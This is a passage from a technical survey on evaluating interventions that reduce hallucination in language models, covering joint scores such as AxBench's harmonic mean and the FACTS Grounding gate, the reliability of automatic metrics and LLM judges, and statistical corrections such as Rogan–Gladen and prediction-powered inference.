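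AxBench combines these scores with a harmonic mean, and Xenos and colleagues describe it the same way. For three scores c, r and f, this is 3/(1/c + 1/r + 1/f). An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 1.33. A method therefore can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the bridge more often.

As with true × informative, the order of the calculation matters. If one answer scores 2, 2 and 0 and another scores 0, 2 and 2, each has a harmonic mean of zero, so their average is also zero. Averaging each quality over the two answers first gives 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

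Wu and colleagues also used the joint score to choose the intervention strength. For each of 500 concepts, they tried 14 strengths on ten requests, picked the strength with the highest joint score on five of them, and reported the result on the other five. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89 out of 2. A standard fine-tuning method, LoRA, averaged 0.62. Steering along the average difference between texts with and without the concept averaged 0.24, and steering with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into many separate features, averaged 0.17.

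*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes the last result. It reports that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on the same benchmark when researchers use supervised data to choose and label the features.

A low score on AxBench is hard to interpret because it can result from too little steering or too much. In Xenos and colleagues' tests, models with no steering scored between 0.15 and 0.17, presumably because they wrote good answers that rarely mentioned the concept. A model steered so hard that it wrote nothing but "Golden Gate Bridge" could score just as low. Anyone trying to improve a method therefore has to look at the three separate scores.

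AxBench does not measure truth, so it can't show whether an intervention reduces hallucination. An evaluator could replace its concept score with a factuality score and keep the rest of the scoring. The harmonic mean would then penalize broken text much more heavily than an arithmetic mean would, which seems right for text that people have to read.

### The gate in FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a gate against evasive answers. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, introduced it with 1,719 prompts, each containing a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model has to answer from the document alone. LLM judges make two decisions about each response:

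1. Does the response address the request well enough? If not, it is ineligible.
2. Does the prompt support every claim that needs support? One unsupported claim makes the response inaccurate.

An ineligible response counts as inaccurate even if the document supports all of it. One example request is to summarise the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The ineligible response is that wind energy is good because it's renewable and clean, but that it has some challenges too.

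Suppose the document fully supports 80 of a model's 100 responses, but 12 of those 80 are too vague to be useful. The gate lowers the score from 80% to 68%. Because both decisions are yes or no, the score is the share of responses that are both faithful and responsive. The counting version of true × informative uses the same rule, with truth in place of faithfulness.

The newest version, FACTS Grounding v2, keeps the gate and uses improved judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. The margins of error are about two points, so the order of those last three means little. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. The scores don't separate responses with unsupported claims from responses that didn't address the request, so they don't show how much each contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's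 25.8% failure rate.

A companion test with questions about images reports both component scores. A response passes if it covers the essential facts on a list that people wrote and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One otherwise correct description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white text when it was in black. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its responses, avoided contradictions in 58.8% and did both in 46.9%. GPT-5 did both in 44.1% but avoided contradictions in 64.7%. Someone worried mainly about false statements would prefer GPT-5, despite its lower joint score.

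On this test, multiplying the averages would give Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.8%, which is lower than the count. A model that recognises what is in the picture probably tends both to cover the facts and to avoid contradictions, so the two successes occur together. On TruthfulQA, the product was too high, so an evaluator can't correct a product by always adjusting it in the same direction.

A gate can also apply to an intervention setting as a whole instead of a single answer. When Xenos and colleagues steered models towards emotions and personality traits, they considered only settings where fluency and relevance to the prompt both exceeded 85%, and reported the strongest effect among these. They repeated the comparison with other thresholds, and their method still performed best. Checking other thresholds is good practice because there is rarely a strong reason to choose 85% over 80%. They also multiplied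 scores for TruthfulQA and took a harmonic mean for AxBench, so their results table contains three kinds of joint score.

### When to use a single number

The best argument for a joint score is that somebody has to pick a setting. For each method and layer, AxBench involves 500 concepts at 14 strengths, or 7,000 combinations, which is too many to compare by hand on three separate scores. Automatic tuning and leaderboards also need a rule for deciding which of two results is better. Choosing the formula before the experiment also stops researchers from emphasising whichever score improved.

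A combined score used to choose a model should not be the only evidence that the model is good, because it can hide large differences on individual tests. The FACTS suite's main score is an average over four tests, and o3 (52.0) and Claude 4.5 Opus (51.3) are nearly equal on it. But Claude scored 62.1% on FACTS Grounding against 36.2% for o3, while o3 scored 57.1% on recalling facts from memory against Claude's 30.6%. A company that wants document summaries would be wrong to choose o3 for its slightly higher average. The leaderboard's developers recommend looking at the four tests separately and offer the average to make comparison easier.

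A joint score also doesn't measure qualities outside its formula, so they can get worse while the score improves. Without a safeguard for unfamiliar prompts, COBRAS raised Llama-3.1-8B's true × informative score from 43.0% to 68.1%, the highest of the steering methods that Dalili and colleagues compared on this model. But the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.7% to 1.3%. Adding the safeguard, which weakens the steering on prompts unlike those in TruthfulQA, brought accuracy on GSM8K back to 48.6% but lowered the joint score to 64.8%. Anyone selecting by the joint score alone would therefore have chosen the version without the safeguard.

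Huang concludes from published comparisons that evaluators must measure faithfulness, factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately, and Flamich and colleagues' proof about translation also counts against relying on one score. Evaluators can still use a joint score to narrow down the candidates. With yes-or-no labels, they can publish the full result as four counts: answers that are true and informative, true but uninformative, false but informative, and false and uninformative. Readers can then calculate either version of true × informative, or apply whatever penalty for false answers suits their use. Fluency needs a separate figure, because the writing can get worse without changing any of the four counts.

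## How well automatic metrics agree with human judgement

A joint score can be no more reliable than the scores that go into it, so evaluators also need to test the metrics themselves. Researchers do this testing, called meta-evaluation, in three main ways. They compare a metric's results with human labels, damage good answers on purpose to see whether the score falls, and check whether a metric that works on one model or dataset also works on others.

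### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the metric and the human label match. A useless metric can score high on it if one label is very common. For example, if experts give 86% of summaries the top mark for fluency, a metric that gives every summary the top mark will agree with them 86% of the time.

Chance-corrected measures allow for this. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label:

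kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The always-top-marks judge has a kappa of zero, because its chance agreement is also 86%.

Some metrics score how suspicious an answer looks instead of giving it a label. A common test for these metrics is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, no matter how common hallucinations are.

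AUROC and correlation can't show that a judge is too harsh throughout, because they depend on how scores vary from answer to answer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese school essays. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Moving to a newer version of a judge shifted scores by up to 133 points. An evaluator who upgraded the judge between testing the original and altered models could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of the intervention.

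### A metric that works on one dataset only

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six types of hallucination metric on four datasets, 37 language models and five decoding methods. The metrics ranged from word overlap to an LLM judge, which was GPT-4o mini, although the paper calls it GPT-4. They compared the metrics with labels only on existing answers from two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval. Begin contains chatbot replies that people had labelled, and HaluEval pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT was asked to write.

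The team reported weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for both labels. The table compares the judge with Critic, a small classifier trained on dialogue. The kappas are calculated from the team's published recall figures and label counts.

| Answers | F1 if every answer is called hallucinated | Critic, F1 | Judge, F1 | Critic, kappa | Judge, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
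| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Critic worked well on only one of the three Begin collections, Wizard of Wikipedia, probably because its developers built their training data by correcting conversations from that collection. Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as doing well on all three, which is true by F1. But over 80% of the replies in the other two collections were hallucinated, and Critic called about 97% of them hallucinated. Measured by kappa, it did little better than chance there.

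The consistency score from the UniEval package labelled 2,949 of the 2,950 CMU replies as hallucinated and still got an F1 of 0.75. It agreed with the human labels on 83% of the replies, the same share as the LLM judge, but its kappa was zero, compared with about 0.5 for the judge.

Kulkarni and colleagues used the 37 models to check whether metric scores changed in plausible directions. Most metrics recorded fewer hallucinations after instruction tuning, and fewer with greedy decoding or beam search than with random sampling. Only the LLM judge consistently showed an effect of model size. The team counts this against the other metrics, but this is weak evidence because larger models are not always more truthful, as GPT-3's answers about broken mirrors showed. Gemma models also confused the comparison by often declining to answer, which lowered their scores on a metric based on similarity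 to the source and raised them on Critic and the LLM judge.

### Word overlap and answer length

Many studies of hallucination detectors have used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, to decide which answers count as hallucinated. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Its score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence makes up. A common rule treats any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

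*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of word-overlap scores misjudging answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so only one of the twelve words matches, and the correct answer scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, the model replied "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

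One study took answers from two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to questions from three standard collections, and labelled each answer with both ROUGE and GPT-4o mini as a judge. On one collection, NQ-Open, 7.8% of Mistral's answers counted as correct under ROUGE and 39.0% under GPT-4o mini.

They then tested several hallucination detectors against each set of labels. One of these, semantic entropy, measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. They also tried counting the tokens in the answer. The table gives AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open.

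| Signal | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector in the study, because ROUGE penalises long answers. With the judge's labels, length was a weak signal but better than guessing, since wrong answers tended to be longer. The paper describes the fall in perplexity's AUROC as 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the lower figure. As a percentage of the higher figure, 0.852, the fall is 31%. The effect also varied between models. For Llama on the same questions, perplexity's AUROC fell only from 0.709 to 0.700.

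The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the content. After four rounds of duplication, the AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964. Under ROUGE, an intervention could therefore appear to reduce hallucination by shortening answers, or to increase it by making the model repeat itself. Claim precision has the opposite bias, because repeating a true claim raises it.

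The case for the LLM judge rests on a human study with some problems. Three volunteers labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge matched their labels far better than ROUGE did, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.57. According to the appendix, the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, which would make the results unrepresentative of ordinary answers. But the paper also reports that each method found 95.7% of the hallucinations, which is impossible if they disagreed on every answer. The examples and the gap between 7.8% and 39.0% are better reasons to distrust ROUGE on wordy answers. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the two methods scored Llama almost the same on NQ-Open, at 28.1% and 29.2% correct.

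### Answers with known amounts of damage

Detecting a wrong answer is easier than judging how wrong a long one is. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested the harder task. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and produced five versions of each answer:

1. A language model paraphrased the correct answer.
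2. Software picked out its factual details, such as names, dates and quantities, leaving out any that appeared in the question.
3. A language model ranked these details by importance, and the pipeline divided the most important ones into four groups.
4. A language model falsified one group at a time, so each version kept the earlier errors and added new ones.

In an answer about American independence, the first damaged version moves the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second also changes the year to 1781, and the last has the colonies escaping Spanish rule.

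A good metric should give a lower score to each more damaged version of an answer. Kendall's correlation between score and damage is −1 if the score always falls as the damage increases and 0 if there is no relationship. For six open models acting as direct judges, which compared the whole answer with the reference, the correlation ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. For three claim-based metrics, it ranged from −0.94 to −0.96.

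Most of these comparisons change the model as well as the method. Only Llama 3.3 70B was used in both methods, with −0.86 as a direct judge and −0.94 when it split the text into claims and a small specialised classifier checked them. If there were no tied scores, direct judging would have put 93% of pairs in the right order and claim-based scoring 97%. Claim-based scoring still looks better for this purpose, but the advantage is modest. The study also didn't test any current frontier model as a judge.

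The test also favours claim-based metrics, because the damage consists of separate false details, which these metrics count. By contrast, FActScore did no better than guessing on the rearranged stories described earlier. Gharsallah and colleagues did not test whether harmless changes affect the scores, but they cite earlier work in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores given by some specialised fact-checkers.

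### Keeping fluency and factuality apart

When an evaluator asks for two scores, each should change only with the quality it measures. A direct test is to damage one quality, leave the other alone and see which scores change. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in 18 ways to 1,000 texts, mostly using GPT-4 to write the damaged versions. Forty annotators checked which qualities each kind of damage ought to affect. The table shows how many points the scores from GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, fell on average after the damage.

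| Damage | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 3.49 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Plausible details that the source lacks | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Redundant phrases | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Contradictions of the source lowered the fluency score almost as much as misspellings did, although the sentences were still well written. Misspellings had a smaller effect on the faithfulness score. Redundant phrases barely affected the fluency score, even though the instructions mentioned repetition, and the human annotators tended to overlook them too. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing errors relevant to the quality being scored, but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

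This kind of spillover could hide the harm an intervention does to fluency. Suppose a judge takes one fluency point off every answer that contains a false statement. If an intervention cuts the share of such answers from 40% to 20%, the average fluency score rises by 0.2 points even if the writing is no more fluent, which is enough to hide a real drop of the same size.

To keep factual errors from affecting fluency scores, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge not to penalise false or implausible claims. Hu and colleagues found that such instructions helped only slightly and inconsistently, though both of their main judges are now old. Evaluators can test a current judge by replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in otherwise identical answers and checking whether the fluency score changes.

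Asking for each score separately may help more. Raters of all kinds tend to let an overall impression influence their separate scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the effect was first documented in human raters in 1920, and has judges consider one criterion at a time because of it. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring each quality in a separate request halved the halo effect. He found no credible evidence that it was stronger in LLM judges than in trained human graders.

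Untrained people may be worse at telling one quality of a summary from another. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, point out that the crowd workers who rated SummEval scored its four qualities almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished them. Two recent open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, were closer to the experts in this respect. Yet on fluency, both the models and the crowd workers agreed with the experts worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was −0.42 for Gemma 3, −0.11 for Qwen 3.5 and −0.39 for the crowd workers.

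A negative alpha can mean that a judge ranks texts backwards, but it can also result from scoring everything much lower than the experts do. The instructions may have encouraged low scores, since they asked for text without formatting problems and the SummEval summaries are all in lower case. When Haldar and colleagues trained a simple model on the judges' internal states to predict the experts' ratings, agreement on fluency rose to between 0.56 and 0.60. Rescaling the judges' scores in a similar way helped less. The internal states therefore seem to contain information about fluency that is missing from the scores.

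Judges also mix up qualities more on some tasks than on others. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges gave similar scores to different qualities of creative writing even when some were objectively weaker. The problem was smaller for role-play, where the instructions specified deductions for particular faults. In *DiscoX* (2025), a translation benchmark, experts reviewed 250 verdicts on each quality and upheld 98.4% on accuracy and 95.2% on fluency. These rates are probably a little high, because it is easier to agree with an existing verdict than to reach the same one independently.

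### Confident wording

Tone can also affect factuality scores. A review of medical applications, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes judges that rewarded fluent answers despite factual errors and treated an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added hedges and expressions of certainty to answers and found that all the judges were affected, though more capable ones were affected less. However, in one experiment the judges rated wrong answers less favourably when they sounded more certain.

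A judge can also be too insensitive to how confidently a claim is stated. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers edited each claim in one of two ways. Some edits changed only the register, word order or format, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim go beyond the evidence, for example by removing "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Three people confirmed which edits changed the meaning.

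Seven judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of the harmless edits and only 32% of the edits that should have mattered. Extending a claim to a new domain changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, but removing a hedge changed it only 21% of the time. Stability under harmless edits is not enough, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would be perfectly stable. Missing changes in hedging matters most to evaluators who define hallucination as confident error. If an intervention turned "It may be Sydney" into "It is definitely Sydney", or the reverse, these judges might well miss the difference.

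A reference answer can reduce the influence of style. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no preference for longer exam answers, even among small judge models, when the grading instructions included the official answer. Without the instructions, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other.

### When the human labels are wrong

All the agreement figures above use human labels as the correct answers, but annotators make mistakes, and surveys of annotation practice show that they often follow different rules. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect metric will agree with only 90% of them. A metric that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the annotators', will agree with 82%. A metric that has learned to copy the annotators' mistakes could agree with all the labels.

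Some apparent failures of metrics are errors in the labels. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a check from TRUE, a 2022 collection of 11 labelled datasets. Its developers looked at 80 examples where their three best metrics all disagreed with the label, and found that the label was wrong in 35. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the error rate for the whole collection is presumably much lower.

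High agreement can be misleading too. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the labels in five public datasets from surface features alone. They matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a test in which people choose between two chatbot answers. A judge could therefore agree with these labels noticeably more often than chance by responding to style.

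The best way to address this problem is to plant errors. If a researcher changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" in a sentence naming Australia's capital, the sentence is false regardless of what annotators think. Planted errors showed that the DeepFact specialists made mistakes, whereas comparing annotators with each other could have shown only that they disagreed.

Edits do not always have the intended effect. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Annotators judged that 67% of the first batch of 46 edits changed the claim. After the team filtered out such phrases, the figure fell to 11%, but one annotator still thought that explanatory additions often changed a claim, while the other two rarely thought so. The team had to exclude these edits from its results.

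Planted errors may also be unlike the errors that models make naturally. Every error in BUMP, a 2023 test set, was written by a person because its developers found that errors written by models were systematically different. Gharsallah and colleagues found their planted errors about as suitable as an expert's, but this comparison did not include real hallucinations. In their independence example, the first damaged version dates the Declaration to August 5 but still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and puts the vote "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could notice the contradiction without the reference or any knowledge of history.

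Natural hallucinations are usually harder to catch than planted errors, because the model wrote them after assigning them a high probability, and a judge trained on similar text may do the same. Tests with planted errors therefore tend to overestimate how well a judge catches natural ones, especially when it has no reference to check against. Human labels on a model's real answers cover natural errors but are sometimes wrong, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test. The real answers should come from both the original and the altered model, because an intervention can change which errors remain, and a judge that was reliable on the original model's errors may be worse at catching the altered model's.

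## Estimating hallucination rates with an imperfect judge

An evaluator can estimate a hallucination rate well using a judge that makes mistakes, as long as they know how often it makes each kind of mistake. But an intervention can change the judge's error rates as well as the model's hallucination rate.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the reported rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-hallucinated answers it passes. Papers that measure accuracy instead of hallucination usually treat a correct answer as the positive case, which swaps the two terms.

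Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and hallucinates in 200 of them, so the true rate is 20%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 flags 170 of those 200. With a specificity of 0.90, it also wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. It therefore reports 250 hallucinations, or 25%. In general, if π is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the reported rate r is

r = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

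Missed hallucinations lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it. For this judge, the two errors cancel out when the true rate is 40%. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 40% and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for accuracy scores, which an imperfect judge inflates for weak models and deflates for strong ones.

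Solving the equation for the true rate gives

π = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper is about medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. In the example, the correction gives 0.15/0.75 = 20%, the true rate.

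The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags hallucinated and sound answers equally often. When J is close to 0, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. For example, a judge with a specificity of 0.90 should flag 10% of answers even if none are hallucinated, so if it flags only 8%, the corrected rate falls below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative results to zero.

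### When the intervention changes the judge's errors

Now suppose an intervention makes the model hedge without making it more accurate. "The capital is Sydney" becomes "The capital appears to be Sydney", which is still false. A judge's verdicts can depend on wording, and here its sensitivity falls to 0.60. It flags 120 of the 200 hallucinated answers and the same 80 sound ones as before, so the measured hallucination rate is 20%.

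| | Original model | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rate the judge reports | 25% | 20% |
| Corrected with the original sensitivity | 20% | 13.3% |
| Corrected with each version's own sensitivity | 20% | 20% |

The judge's figures show a five-point improvement that didn't happen. Correcting both figures with the original sensitivity increases the false improvement to 6.7 points, because a shared correction divides the difference between the two reported rates by J. Dividing by a positive J can enlarge a false difference but can't remove or reverse it.

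Checking the judge only on the altered model's answers would not help either. On those answers, the 80 misses happen to equal the 80 false alarms, so the judge's figure of 20% is correct and the judge looks reliable. Using the error rates from those answers to correct the original model's figure would give 30%, making it look as if hallucination had fallen by ten points when it had not. The evaluator has to check the judge on outputs from both versions.

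Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that results from reusing old error rates. In the notation used here, it is

[π × (new Se − old Se) + (1 − π) × (old Sp − new Sp)] / old J

For the hedging example this is 0.20 × (−0.25)/0.75, or −6.7 points. In the formula, changes in specificity matter more when hallucinations are rare, because most answers are then sound. The same false improvement would have appeared if hedging had raised specificity from 0.90 to about 0.96 without changing sensitivity.

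Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But one judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

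On mathematics questions the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J between them was not statistically significant for either judge. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 5.7 points with one judge and 8.9 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. So an evaluator can't safely reuse old error rates just because a test finds no significant change in them. In the hedging example, a fall in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.75 would create a false improvement of two points, and 40 hallucinated answers from each version would usually be too few to detect the fall.

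Output length may also affect a judge's accuracy. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that graded AI agents' attempts at web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long attempts probably involve harder tasks. Neither this analysis nor Fiedler's compares a model before and after an intervention to reduce hallucination, but such interventions often change the length and style of answers.

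### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct a judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. For a hallucination rate, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random sample of the model's answers and have people label them.
2. Run the judge on those answers and on a much larger set that nobody has labelled.
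3. On the labelled answers, subtract the judge's rate from the human rate. This is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers.

The estimator is therefore

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge flags 25% of 2,000 unlabelled answers from the original model. In a labelled sample of 200, people find 40 hallucinated answers and the judge flags 50. Adding the difference between the human and judge rates in the labelled sample gives an estimate of 25% + (20% − 25%), or 20%. After the intervention, the judge flags 20% of the unlabelled answers, and people and the judge each flag 40 of the 200 labelled ones. The estimate is again 20%, so the correction removes the false five-point improvement in the judge's flag rate.

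The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. Its 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N)

where n is the number of labelled answers and N the number of unlabelled ones. N is usually large, so the width depends mostly on how often the judge and the human labels differ. A poor judge can make the interval wider than if the evaluator had ignored it. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

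estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is the same as under the original method when λ is 1. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

The table shows 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the hedging example. They come from the published variance formulas, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and 2,000 unlabelled answers for each version.

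| Method | Original model | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each version's own error rates | ±6.3 | ±10.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 | ±5.8 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±4.2 | ±4.9 |

The order of the last three rows holds beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ does as well as the most efficient estimator they derive.

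Prediction-powered inference also needs fresh labels for each version. Reusing the original model's correction of −5 points would give 15% for the hedged answers. Lee and colleagues point out a case where the Rogan–Gladen correction is the better choice. If an intervention cuts the true rate to 10% and leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, the judge will report 17.5%. The old sensitivity and specificity correct this to 10%, while the old prediction-powered correction gives 12.5%. But the evaluator can't know that the error rates are unchanged without labelling some of the new answers, and those labels would also allow a fresh prediction-powered estimate.

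The method also doesn't always work well in practice. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the difference at 14.9 points when the true difference was 4.8, which fell outside its interval. When a judge is this poor, he recommends weakening the claim rather than looking for a better formula.

### Estimating the difference directly

With 200 labels for each version, the PPI++ margins above combine to a margin of about 6.4 points on the difference between the two rates, so a real five-point improvement would often go undetected.

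Using the same prompts for both versions usually helps. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the difference between two systems' scores on each prompt. In the hedging example, the judge's scores show a drop of five points on both the unlabelled and the labelled pairs of answers. People find no change on the labelled pairs, so the correction is +5 and the estimated effect is zero.

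Gao and colleagues tested this on six collections of machine translations with human scores for every output, so they could hide most of the scores and compare their estimates with the full results. Using different source texts for the two systems increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the collection. They also built 95% intervals from an LLM judge's scores alone, which were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With many judge labels, the judge's average score can be estimated precisely, but it may be far from the average human score. The prediction-powered intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. With few labels, though, the usual significance test for this method can produce too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues offer a safer permutation test.

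### Reporting an interval

An interval for a corrected rate has to account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as about the answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for such an interval under the Rogan–Gladen correction. When they used it to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots, 95% to 99% of the intervals contained the true rate, but the average widths ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points. *AI reviewers* instead uses a simulation that repeatedly redraws the papers and the judge's error rates, applies the correction each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

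In the hedging example, 200 human labels give Rogan–Gladen intervals that are 13 and 20 points wide. In one plot in Lee and colleagues' paper, about 200 labels appear to give an interval narrower than ten points, but the corrected accuracy there is exactly zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

Evaluators also have to decide in advance when to stop labelling. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations, so an evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks decisive will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Intervals designed to remain valid under repeated checking contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of the simulations, but they are wider.

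Fiedler recommends that papers state which correction they used and whether the compared models shared error rates, and that they report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the human ones. With very many judge labels, PPI++ can save a fraction ρ² of the human labels without widening the confidence interval. When two models are compared on the same prompts, ρ is the correlation between the human and judge score differences.

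A judge with high agreement doesn't necessarily save many labels. The judge in the hedging example classifies 89% of the original model's answers correctly, but ρ² is 0.48, so it can save at most 48% of the labels. After the intervention it still classifies 84% of the answers correctly, but ρ² drops to 0.25. Agreement stays high mainly because most answers are sound.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no scores, ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model answers correctly. No unbiased method that uses only the judge's labels and human labels can then save more than half of the human labels. In their tests, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models at the time judged much weaker ones. The limit is less restrictive when judging is easier than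 answering, for example because the judge has a reference answer.

As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4. At that level, using the judge helps about as much as collecting 50% more human labels.

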